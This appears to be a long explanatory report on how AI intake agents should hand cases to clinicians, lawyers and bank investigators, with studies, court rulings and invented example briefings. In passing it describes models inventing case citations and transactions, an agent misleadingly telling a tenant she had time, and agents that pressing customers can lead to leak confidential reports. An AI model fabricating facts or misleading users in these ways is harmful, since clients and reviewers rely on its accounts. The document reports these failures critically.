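In the other 44 surveys, clinicians rated the preparation as helpful in 75% of cases and trusted the information in 64%. In 57%, they thought the preparation had probably or definitely changed what they did. These surveys cover fewer than half the visits, and clinicians who liked the system may have been more willing to answer.

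Some clinicians found it inefficient to receive the emailed record outside their preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice. When a trainee saw the patient, the email went to the trainee but not to the supervising doctor, who had to oversee the final plan. A briefing should therefore appear in the patient's record at the time the clinician normally prepares, and everyone responsible for the decision should receive it.

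In interviews, ten clinicians said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more checking it. They compared AMIE's records to those of a third-year medical student. The doctors who had supervised the chats worried about anchoring, or settling too early on the first explanation one hears. The accuracy figures give some grounds for this worry. AMIE's full list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%.

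Even the 90% may be somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians could have read AMIE's list before deciding.

The researchers chose not to show clinicians AMIE's internal reasoning because it was too long to read before a visit. Their later analysis suggests that clinicians lost little by not seeing it, because AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on but was unrelated to whether it was right.

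The study had no comparison group, and every clinician was sent both the summary and the transcript, so it can't show whether the summary helped, whether the transcript alone would have worked as well, or whether the main benefit was that patients arrived with their thoughts organized.

### Randomised trials and live services

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study and did have a comparison group. It tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA talked to patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed results for 2,069 of them. The 111 participating specialists read each report just before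 the patient came in.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and four seconds reading the report for the comparison group. With reading time included, PreA saved them just over a minute per patient. Specialists also rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care (3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73).

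The comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, which makes that rating less impressive. Almost any relevant information would have been an improvement. Patients who had used PreA had also just rehearsed their story, which could have shortened the consultation even if nobody read the report. At an average reading speed, 15 seconds is enough for only about 60 words of English, so the specialists probably skimmed. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named the suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, and 56 named the history.

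Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists had simply adopted the AI's conclusions by testing whether a computer could tell the specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. It did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the specialists were not simply copying the AI, but does not show that their diagnoses were right.

A smaller trial could separate the effect of the summary from that of the suggested diagnosis. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) is a registered plan to randomise about 150 specialist clinic visits in China into three groups. One group would follow the usual routine, another would begin with an AI summary, and the third would begin with a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment plan. The outcomes include consultation time, how much doctors rely on the AI's draft, and whether their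 diagnosis matches an expert's.

The registry entry contains no results. With about 50 visits in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large gain in accuracy, such as a rise from 70% to 92%. The trial also has no group of doctors who read the transcript.

Vedadi and colleagues describe several services that already combine a medical chatbot with review by a professional. At K Health, a telehealth company, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reviews the transcript and talks to the patient, and nobody receives a prescription without a doctor's review. At Alan, a French company, a general practitioner must rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes the patient's summary.

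In India, community health workers can ask questions of a chatbot called ASHABot. When it can't answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The services differ in how much the professional has to read. Alan's doctors need no briefing because they follow the chat from the start, but each conversation then takes a good deal of a doctor's attention. None of these descriptions includes a test of different handoff records.

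### The medical fields

A medical briefing still needs the general fields, such as the decision, the deadline and the next owner. The studies above and recent work on medical interviews suggest adding eight medical items.

The patient's own words should come first, because a medical term may already be an interpretation. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI interviews, that a patient who feels "dizzy" may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness. They also warn that a summary could turn "I think this is anxiety" into "symptoms caused by anxiety". The briefing should include any cause the patient suspects, but present it as the patient's view.

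A medical briefing should have room for more than one concern. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the doctor described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. Patients typically gave two symptoms and doctors one. Two people had to leave the Boston study after it emerged in the chat that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart.

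The timeline should use calendar dates and separate the start of a symptom from a recent change. An AI can easily get dates wrong. In one Boston chat, AMIE recorded a past operation as a future one, and the supervising doctor had to correct it. If the patient gives only a rough date, the briefing should not make it more precise.

**Danger signs**, which doctors often call red flags, should have their own field near the top. In g-AMIE's fixed format, a danger sign has to go somewhere in the history of the illness, where a hurried reader could miss it. Staff still have to learn of possible emergencies during the chat, for example if a patient who came about a rash mentions that she became breathless this morning.

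**Symptoms denied and symptoms not asked about.** Sorin and Klang recommend recording a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it. This matters because chatbots leave many relevant questions unasked. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots on 66 simulated cases, using checklists doctors had written for each case. The best chatbot, which had detailed instructions and reasoned before each question, covered 72.3% of the items. A version with neither covered little more than half, as did a commercial symptom checker with multiple-choice questions.

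All four language-model versions used the same small model and had at most 15 turns, so a stronger system might cover more. But human clinicians in the g-AMIE study also left gaps, covering only about half of the danger-sign questions or fewer, and Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician would not be expected to ask them all. Unlike a doctor who takes the history, a reviewer won't know which questions were skipped unless the briefing lists them.

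The briefing needs to list an unasked question only if it concerns a danger sign for this complaint or its answer could change the plan, because a full list would fill pages.

**Medicines and allergies.** This field should include medicines bought without a prescription, as the ibuprofen case shows. It should also record how the patient actually takes each medicine, since a prescription doesn't show whether or how they take it. For each allergy, it should describe the reaction, and "none known" should mean that the patient answered the question.

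The briefing should state whether each fact came from the patient, a relative or an earlier record, and how old it is, since a symptom in last year's notes may have gone away. It should also include measurements taken at home, labelled as such. Patient actors in the g-AMIE study could report their temperature or blood pressure, but g-AMIE often left the objective section empty, and the human clinicians did better on that section.

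**Possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against.** A bare list encourages the doctor to accept the first item. A line of evidence beside each diagnosis gives the doctor something to check. In the gallbladder case, a reviewer could have compared the reason for ranking the diagnosis as less likely with the transcript and noticed the missing pain. One line per diagnosis is probably enough, since reviewers in that study often deleted long justifications.

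**Urgency.** The briefing should propose how soon the patient needs care and where, and list the changes that would make the case more urgent. In the g-AMIE study, all three groups sometimes failed to recommend a consultation in person or by video when the patient needed one, and reviewers often added more urgent steps. In the stomach case, the reviewer told the patient to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before her examination, especially with blood or severe pain. Reviewers also asked for the setting, such as an emergency department or a family practice, because the right next step depends on it.

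The briefing should record **what the patient was told**, including any possible diagnoses, any safety advice and when to expect a reply. A doctor who phones a patient needs to know, for example, whether the AI has already mentioned cancer. The Boston version of AMIE discussed possible diagnoses. g-AMIE was not supposed to, but it did tell one patient that a more detailed blood pressure log would be helpful.

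### An example: a swollen calf

In this invented case, a 52-year-old woman writes to her family practice's AI agent at 8:40 on Monday 9 March. Her left calf is sore and swollen, and she thinks she pulled a muscle at the gym. The agent may take a history but not give individual advice, so it passes the case to the duty doctor. Near the end of the chat, it summarises what she has told it and asks whether there is anything else. She then mentions that she flew home from a holiday the previous Wednesday.

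| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Approve an appointment today, or choose another response? Reply promised by 10:00 | Practice rules; turn 20 |
| Complaint | "My left calf is sore and it's got bigger." She thinks she pulled a muscle at the gym | Turns 1 and 3 |
| Timeline | Wed 4 March: eight-hour flight. Thu 5 March: gym, no sudden pain. Sat 7 March: soreness began. Sun 8 March: swelling began, worse today | Turns 3, 5 and 18 |
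| Danger signs | Denied: breathlessness, chest pain. **NOT ASKED:** coughing up blood, fainting | Turn 9; search of whole transcript |
| Other symptoms | Reported: slight redness, noticed by her husband. Denied: fever (37.0 °C at 8:30, home thermometer). **NOT ASKED:** earlier blood clots (none in her record) | Turns 7 and 11; search of whole transcript; practice record |
| Medicines and allergies | **CONFLICT:** she takes "just vitamins", but her record lists oestrogen tablets, prescribed on 10 February. Penicillin allergy (rash), not confirmed today | Turn 13; practice record |
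| Possible diagnoses | Blood clot in a deep vein. For: swelling in one leg, long flight, oestrogen if she takes it. Against: exercise could explain the soreness | Agent's assessment |
| | Pulled muscle. For: recent exercise. Against: no sudden pain at the gym, swelling getting worse | Agent's assessment |
| | Skin infection. For: redness. Against: no fever | Agent's assessment |
| Urgency | See her today and arrange an ultrasound scan. Ambulance if she is breathless, has chest pain, coughs up blood or faints | Agent's proposal |
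| What she was told | No diagnosis. Standard advice to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness. A doctor will reply by 10:00 | Turns 19 and 20 |
| Next owner | Dr Osei, duty doctor | Practice rota |

The danger signs that the patient has not been asked about are the most urgent items in the table. A clot in the leg can travel to the lungs, and coughing up blood or fainting would suggest that it already has. Dr Osei should phone the patient and ask about both before doing anything else. If either has happened, the patient needs an ambulance.

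The conflict over the tablets matters less at this point. Oestrogen tablets raise the risk of a clot, so Dr Osei will want to know whether the patient takes them. But the flight and the swelling are reason enough to examine her today, even if she never took them. Dr Osei can book the appointment first and ask about the tablets when the patient arrives.

A better agent would have asked about the danger signs itself. When the software finds a gap like this while the patient is still in the chat, it can send the question back to the agent. It should alert the doctor at the same time, in case the patient doesn't answer.

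A short paragraph could have summarized the same conversation: "52-year-old woman with a left calf strain after exercise. Denies fever and chest symptoms. Takes only vitamins." A doctor who read only this might reasonably recommend rest. The summary presents the patient's guess as a diagnosis and leaves out the flight. "Chest symptoms" is broader than her two denials because it includes coughing up blood, which nobody asked about. The summary also repeats her answer about medicines without mentioning that it conflicts with her record.

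The briefing should help Dr Osei decide, without also having to serve as the medical record or the message to the patient. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were trying to make the text suit patients, other clinicians and billing staff at once. After the phone call, the system can draft a SOAP note for the record and a plain message for the patient, based on what Dr Osei learned and decided.

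## What should a legal briefing contain?

A lawyer who receives a case from an AI agent may not be allowed to take it. The firm may already act for the other side, or the dispute may be in a state where the lawyer has no licence. A legal briefing therefore has to help the lawyer decide whether to accept the client and what to do for them.

### What the lawyer has to settle first

A legal briefing should address conflicts of interest first, because just reading the case can do harm. If a lawyer reads a tenant's confidential account and then learns that the firm represents her landlord, the firm may have to stop acting for both. In the United States, most states have a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.18, which protects people who consult a lawyer even if they never become clients. The agent should therefore collect the names of everyone involved before asking the client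 what happened, and the lawyer should see only those names until the conflict check is complete.

Virginia Legal Aid Society, which takes about 18,000 calls a year, has built an automatic check for conflicts of interest into an AI phone system. The system then sends a paralegal a summary to accept or revise, according to Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift* (2026), a software-written report of a panel discussion. The system was not yet open to callers in January 2026.

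The lawyer also needs to know where the dispute arose, when the next legal deadline falls and what the client wants. The same facts can call for different strategies depending on the client's goal. One tenant facing eviction might want to keep her home, another to get a few more weeks to move, and a third mainly to avoid a court judgment against her.

The lawyer can take the whole case, help with a single document or refer the client elsewhere. In legal aid, the choice depends on income limits and funding rules as well as the strength of the case. Staff at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California must apply more than 30 eligibility rules, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025).

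An agent can flag a client as probably ineligible, but only a person should turn the client away. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five prototypes that Stanford students built with legal aid organisations. One team removed its phone agent's power to reject callers, partly because callers who expected to be rejected might start giving false answers.

### The legal fields

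Clients often don't know which facts matter, so the agent has to ask for the ones they leave out. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key, and the other students included 68.1%, in messages of similar length.

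The briefing should give the full legal names of all parties, including any companies, because a conflict check on a nickname is unreliable. The chronology should list events in date order, even if the client described them in a different order. It should give both the date on each document and the date the client received it, since many time limits run from receipt.

Each fact in a legal briefing needs a source and proof that could persuade a court. A client's statement that "I paid in cash" has a source but may have no proof. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients from 461 Chinese and American court cases, and recorded both what each client believed and what the court record showed. On average, 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. All of these cases reached court, so the share is probably lower among people first asking for help.

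The list of documents should distinguish those the agent has seen from those the client says she has and those nobody has found.

Adverse facts need their own field, because the other side will raise them and a sympathetic summary may play them down. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) uses instructions that have a model label each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for a particular party. A briefing can use the same labels, as long as the facts themselves are worded neutrally.

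Legal issues are best written as questions, so that the agent's first theory does not look like a conclusion. The remedy is what a court or the other side could grant, which may be less than the client wants.

Every authority, meaning a statute or court decision that supports a legal point, needs to be checked against the original to confirm that it exists, is still in force and supports the point. Language models can invent convincing authorities. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

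One of the Stanford teams avoided the problem by not letting the model write citations. Its tool helps tenants who lost an eviction case because they missed a deadline. The legal argument and citations come from fixed templates that a lawyer has reviewed, and the model writes only the tenant's account of what happened. That works for a standard court form, but less well for an unusual case with no template.

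The briefing should record anything the agent told the client about the law, because the client may already have acted on it. The lawyer may also need to know whether the agent went beyond giving information. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes an Ohio case in which a company drafted a court document for two homeowners facing foreclosure. This was unauthorised legal practice under Ohio's rules, and the company had to refund its $995 fee and stop drafting court documents for people in the state. In the audit, a chatbot may explain the available options in general terms, as long as it does not favour one.

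### An example: an eviction with one important date

In this invented case, Dana Reyes contacts a legal aid organisation in San Bernardino at 7:40 p.m. on Monday 18 May 2026. She begins with a leaking bathroom, moves on to her landlord's temper, and explains the unpaid rent only at turn 11. She mentions the court papers once, at turn 7:

> "The mold is behind the bed and my son's asthma got worse, I have pictures. I texted Rick about it in February and he said he'd send somebody. Then a guy handed me a bunch of court papers on the 6th, and that same week my car died so I missed work. Anyway Rick texted Friday that if I pay by the 29th he'll forget the whole thing."

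The agent replies that the landlord's offer "gives you some time" and asks about the mould. At the end of the chat, it promises that somebody will contact her within two working days.

Reyes's deadline to respond is Wednesday 20 May, but someone skimming this conversation would find only one date that looks like a deadline, 29 May. Under section 1167 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a tenant who receives eviction papers in person has ten days to respond, not counting weekends and court holidays. The first of those days is Thursday 7 May and the tenth is 20 May. Rick's text does not pause this period. If Reyes files nothing, Rick can ask the court for a default judgment, and the sheriff could then remove her from the flat.

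An agent that relied on older material could instead wrongly conclude that Reyes had already missed the deadline. Until the end of 2024, California allowed only five court days, which would put the deadline at 13 May.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Accept the case, help only with the court response, or refer? **Response due Wed 20 May** if she received the papers in person on Wed 6 May | Turn 7; section 1167 |
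| Parties and conflicts | Tenant: Dana Reyes. Landlord: "Rick", full name and any company unknown. **CONFLICT CHECK NOT COMPLETE** | Turns 1 and 3 |
| Place and eligibility | Flat in San Bernardino, California. Household of two, about $1,900 a month. Appears to be within the income limit | Turns 2 and 4; no proof of income yet |
| Aim and remedy | "I just need to stay till school's out" (11 June). Possible remedies: dismissal, or an agreed move-out date | Turn 19; agent's assessment |
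| Chronology | Feb: reported mould. Early April: paid $800 of the $1,650 rent in cash. About 20 April: three-day notice on her door. 6 May: court papers. 15 May: offer to drop the case if she pays by 29 May | Turns 7, 11 and 13; all from the client |
| Documents | Seen: none. She says she has: court papers, notice, photographs, texts. Missing: receipt for the cash | Turns 7, 11 and 13 |
| Adverse facts | Owes $850 for April and all of May's rent. Cannot prove the cash payment. Told Rick "we'd probably be gone by summer anyway" | Turns 11 and 16 |
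| Legal issues | Did the notice demand more than she owed? Does the mould reduce the rent due? | Agent's assessment |
| Authorities | Sections 1161(2) and 1167: current text checked. *Green v. Superior Court* (1974), on uninhabitable homes: opinion checked. **REMOVED:** one case in the draft that nobody could find | Official code; law reports |
| What she was told | That the offer "gives you some time". **MISLEADING: the court deadline is earlier.** Contact within two working days, which would be 20 May | Turns 8 and 24 |
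| Next owner | K. Mori, paralegal, to phone at 8:30 on Tuesday. Then A. Brandt, duty lawyer, once the conflict check is clear | Staff rota |

Mori should first ask for a photograph of the front page of the court papers, which names the landlord and the court. Mori should then tell Reyes that the court deadline is still Wednesday, whatever Rick has offered, and ask whether the man handed the papers to her personally. If he left them with somebody else, she may have more time, but the organisation should still work towards 20 May.

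If the conflict check fails, Reyes needs to be told immediately and given the deadline and the name of another organisation, because a referral on Wednesday afternoon would be almost useless.

The amount in the notice could decide the case. A three-day notice has to state the rent that is due, so a demand for the full $1,650 after she had paid $800 could give her a defence. Brandt will need the notice itself and evidence of when she paid.

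### Tests of AI intake

Most published tests of legal intake measure whether software can sort cases or ask useful questions. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) tested a system that matches people with the right kind of lawyer by combining the answers of three inexpensive language models with older methods. On 419 real enquiries to the Oregon State Bar, the system scored 97.4% for including the right category in its top two. Broadly correct answers received half credit, and staff had labelled about 300 of the enquiries only by general area of law.

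In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) later created 200 scenarios in which the client leaves out a fact that should change the legal category. The system's follow-up questions drew out that fact in 69% of them, but in only two of 20 scenarios about domestic violence. Specialists recommend asking about violence in every family case, so fixed questions would be safer here than relying on a model to decide what to ask.

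The Stanford Legal Design Lab's 2025 prototype interviewed tenants for the organisation in San Bernardino. In 16 invented cases, its eligibility assessments matched those of human experts about 90% of the time. In one case it focused on the eviction and failed to highlight a possible claim about mould. Staff received a structured report, which they generally found usable and often better organised than human notes. The plan was to send them the transcript too.

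Zhang and colleagues tested the whole interview with DLawBench, in which 26 models each questioned simulated clients and wrote legal memos that other models graded. GPT-5.5 did best, although newer models have since replaced it.

| Study | Sample | Main result | What staff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenhuis | 419 real enquiries | Scored 97.4% for the right category in the top two | Not tested |
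| Steenhuis and Harvey | 200 invented scenarios | Questions drew out the hidden fact in 69% | Not tested |
| Stanford Legal Design Lab | 16 invented cases | About 90% agreement on eligibility | Structured report |
| Zhang and colleagues | 461 cases with simulated clients | Best model covered 84% of facts but asked 58% of expected questions | Not tested; models graded the memos |

None of these studies compared lawyers working from a briefing with lawyers working from a transcript. They also contain little evidence about whether clients kept their homes or won their cases.

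The Stanford prototypes were not ready for wide release by summer 2026. When paralegals tried the phone agent, they found a broken Spanish version, a routing error and a premature rejection that earlier tests had missed. Another team had two experienced reviewers look for legal defects in the same invented eviction notices. The reviewers disagreed with each other about as often as with the model, so an accuracy figure based on one lawyer's answers may be less reliable than it looks.

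Law firms tend to publish business results instead. LawNext reports that one firm's call abandonment rate fell from 23% to about 1% after it adopted Lexidesk, an AI intake product. The firm supplied these figures, and they do not show whether its lawyers received accurate information.

### Why the lawyer still needs the transcript

A client's exact words may become evidence. Reyes told her landlord that she and her son would "probably be gone by summer anyway". If the briefing paraphrased this as "agreed to leave by summer", Brandt might negotiate as though Reyes had already given up the flat.

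A summary can also put a case into a legal category too early. A woman told a new lawyer, either Steenhuis or Harvey, that a voodoo doll was harming her. An intake system might have closed the case as "no legal problem". Further questions showed that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and the lawyer helped her get a restraining order.

Clients can also mislead an agent with their own legal theories. Zhang and colleagues found that models often accepted a client's view of the case, asked questions that confirmed it and carried it into the memo. The models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little. Mid-Missouri Legal Services lets people correct the category its software assigns, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*. This helps when the software is wrong, but not when the client has the wrong category in mind.

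A chatbot can also lose important facts during a long conversation. In one prototype built by Stanford students, a chatbot interviewed tenants with disabilities and drafted letters to their landlords. If a tenant asked early on for permission to keep an emotional support animal, the model could lose that request and write a polished letter about something else. To prevent this, the students had the system save each key fact as the tenant gave it and write the letter from those facts. The team also concluded that somebody has to review the conversations, because a chatbot may give harmful advice that never appears in the letter.

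### Confidentiality and privilege

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything learned while representing a client. Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to obtain legal advice. A separate American rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York ruled on 10 February 2026 that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents a client had prepared with a public chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on possible defences after learning that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. His lawyers had not instructed him to do this, but he later sent them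 the documents. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his property.

In his written opinion, the judge gave three main reasons for rejecting privilege, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege*. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the provider's privacy policy allowed it to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, including the authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from his lawyers, and they had not asked him to use it.

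Heppner's lawyers also relied on *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extends privilege to some people who help a lawyer advise a client, such as accountants. The judge rejected the comparison, according to National Law Review's *The Intersection of AI and Attorney-Client Privilege*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists possible exceptions for clients who use AI at a lawyer's direction and for business products that promise confidentiality.

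The ruling is therefore narrower than some headlines suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the judge applied ordinary privilege rules and did not hold that using AI automatically gives up protection. Other federal courts do not have to follow the decision, and state courts apply their own privilege law. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected material that a woman had prepared with AI while representing herself in a civil case. She had no lawyer to direct her, but the federal rules for civil cases protect a party's own work as well as a lawyer's.

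In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that Rakoff's decision is flawed and threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. Their objection is strongest for people who cannot afford a lawyer and can only ask a public chatbot.

A client's chat with a law firm's own intake tool has a much stronger claim to privilege than a chat with a public chatbot. The client uses the tool to reach a lawyer, the firm chooses it, and the contract can forbid the supplier to train on conversations or disclose them. California's Evidence Code, which would apply to Reyes, treats a person who consults a lawyer in order to hire one as a client. It also allows disclosure to others where reasonably necessary to pass the information on. These rules support a claim of privilege for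 her chat, but the court in *Heppner* did not decide the question, and a careless contract could weaken the claim.

The agent should also ask whether the client has discussed the case with a public chatbot, and record the answer in the briefing. The other side may be able to demand those conversations, so the lawyer needs to know what they contain. *An AI chatbot can explain your rights* (Malik, 2026) cites a British study in which one in six people with a legal dispute had used a chatbot. The client should not paste the lawyer's briefing or advice into a public chatbot, because the judge in *Heppner* found that sharing privileged information with the provider gave up the privilege.

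Confidentiality also affects how the organisation delivers the summary. For privacy reasons, one legal aid organisation in the Stanford project refused to have intake summaries emailed to callers. An abusive partner who shares the account might read an email about an eviction.

### The lawyer's duty to supervise

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applies the association's model rules to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. It advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough for that consent. Lawyers also have to understand a tool's limits, check its output as closely as the task requires, and make sure their staff use it properly.

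The Florida Bar's Ethics Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, deals more directly with intake. It requires lawyers to tell prospective clients that they are communicating with an AI program, not a lawyer or staff member. It also warns that an overly welcoming chatbot could give legal advice or create a lawyer-client relationship by accident.

Supervision therefore begins before the briefing arrives. In the eviction case, the organisation is responsible for the agent's remark that Reyes had "some time", even if Brandt never sees it. Checking a sample of chats each week could reveal that the agent often treats landlords' offers as deadlines, but Reyes needs the correction on Tuesday morning, while she can still file her response.

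## What should a financial briefing contain?

An AI agent at a bank or brokerage may hand over three kinds of decision: whether to report a customer to the authorities, whether to lend money, and whether to recommend an investment. Each needs its own template, because an investigator needs the account's transactions, a loan officer needs verified income and debts, and an adviser needs to know how much the customer can afford to lose.

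### A suspicious-activity alert

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, if they have reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve certain offences, such as money laundering. Many alerts turn out to be harmless. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of the working hours of financial crime teams. A briefing therefore has to help the investigator close harmless cases as well as report suspicious ones.

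In its guidance on the written part of a report, FinCEN (2003) asks who acted, what they used (such as cash or wire transfers), when, where and how they did it, and why the activity is unusual for this customer. It also asks for the date and amount of each transaction rather than one total.

These headings suit a briefing too, but a briefing comes before the bank has become suspicious, and the report comes after. The briefing therefore also needs to list the transactions the agent examined and the innocent explanations it tested. A bank has 30 calendar days to file the report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

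A financial briefing should name the reporting rule it relies on, because requirements and thresholds vary. Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up cash to avoid that report is an offence called structuring. But according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), amounts close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a separate suspicious activity report. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order that requires money-transfer businesses in some areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards until March 2027.

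### An example: cash from a pumpkin farm

In this invented case, Elena Marsh owns a farm that sells pumpkins every autumn. On Wednesday 28 October 2026, her bank's monitoring software flags four cash deposits and holds a $36,000 transfer. The next morning, she asks the bank's AI agent about the delay:

> "It's pumpkin money, same as every October. The tractor guy won't hold it past Monday. Why is my own money stuck?"

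The agent asks for the tractor invoice, promises an update by Friday at 5 p.m. and passes the case to J. Okafor, an investigator.

With only the chat, Okafor would know about a delayed tractor payment and a plausible explanation for it. Marsh never mentioned the deposits, so Okafor could not see that each one fell just below $10,000, or compare this October with the last. The briefing adds the account data:

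| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and deadlines | Report, close the alert or ask for more information? Last filing date Fri 27 Nov, counted from the alert. Separately: release the transfer? Update promised by Fri 30 Oct, 5 p.m. | Alert; filing rule; turn 6 |
| Who | Elena Marsh, farm owner, customer since 2017. Payee: Hollis Tractor Sales, no earlier payments | Customer file; payment history |
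| What, when and where | Cash deposits at the Mill Street branch: 6 Oct $9,300; 13 Oct $9,600; 20 Oct $9,450; 27 Oct $9,700 (total $38,050). Online transfer of $36,000 attempted 28 Oct | Account records |
| How | Weekly deposits over the counter, then one transfer of most of the money | Account records |
| Why the software flagged it | Four deposits just below $10,000, then a large payment to a new payee | Alert |
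| Transactions examined | All cash deposits and outgoing transfers since 1 Oct 2025 | Log |
| Innocent explanations | Seasonal trade: supported. Cash deposits were $31,000 in Oct 2025 and about $2,000 in most other months | Account records |
| | Tractor purchase: invoice requested, no reply yet | Turn 5 |
| | Another reason for the size of the deposits: **NOT ASKED** | Search of whole transcript |
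| Evidence that could point either way | One deposit of $12,400 in Oct 2025, which the bank reported as a large cash transaction | Account records |
| Next owner | J. Okafor, financial crime team | Case assignment |

The large deposit in 2025 suggests that Marsh was not avoiding reports then, but she may have learned about the reports by making it. The most useful next step is to ask her how she decides when to take cash to the bank. If she says her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash at the farm, Okafor can ask for the policy.

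Suppose the briefing opened with "Likely laundering: repeated deposits just under the reporting limit, followed by rapid movement of funds." The details are accurate, but the label "likely laundering" could lower Okafor's standard of evidence, as recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. Okafor might then never ask about the insurance.

Labels and explanations can sway AI reviewers as well. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had language models look for market manipulation in simulated trading. When the researchers removed names that revealed the traders' roles, the models' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. In a related test, Claude Fable accepted more orders that broke the rules when it could read the trader's reasons for them. It accepted fewer when told to check the rules explicitly. A persuasive message from a customer could similarly mislead an AI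 that triages alerts.

A neutral opening would be: "Four cash deposits below $10,000 were followed by an attempted $36,000 transfer to a new payee. Should you report the case, close it or ask for more information?"

### What may go back into the chat

American law bars banks from telling customers about a suspicious activity report or giving them information that would reveal one. A disclosure could warn a suspect or endanger the person who filed the report. The law limits what the agent can say to Marsh, but less than banks sometimes assume.

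According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), banks may discuss transactions with customers and ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. They may also tell a customer that a delay or an account closure may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. All of this is allowed even if a knowledgeable customer could guess from the facts that a report exists.

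The agent could therefore ask Marsh about her deposits, but it could not tell her that Okafor had filed a report. It also should not tell her that no report exists. If it gave innocent customers that assurance, customers who had been reported could infer this from the agent's silence.

Telling the agent to keep the secret is weak protection, because a customer can keep asking until the agent reveals it. The briefing, Okafor's notes and the filing decision are safer in a system that the customer-facing agent cannot read. Okafor can then send the agent specific questions or approved messages. Small leaks matter too, so FinCEN advises banks to leave customers' names out of report file names.

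Banks generally have to keep a copy of each report and its supporting documents for five years. They can't rely on FinCEN's filing system for copies, because it doesn't let them view reports they have filed. FinCEN doesn't require a bank to document a decision not to file, and suggests that a short statement will usually be enough if the bank chooses to document it.

When an AI has prepared the case, the bank has good reason to store copies of the briefing and the records behind it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to the outcome, and the stored copies would make this possible.

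### Can AI write the report?

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites a FinCEN estimate that drafting a report takes between 25 and 315 minutes. The researchers first gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well, but in complex ones they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. The time spent checking the drafts cancelled out the time saved.

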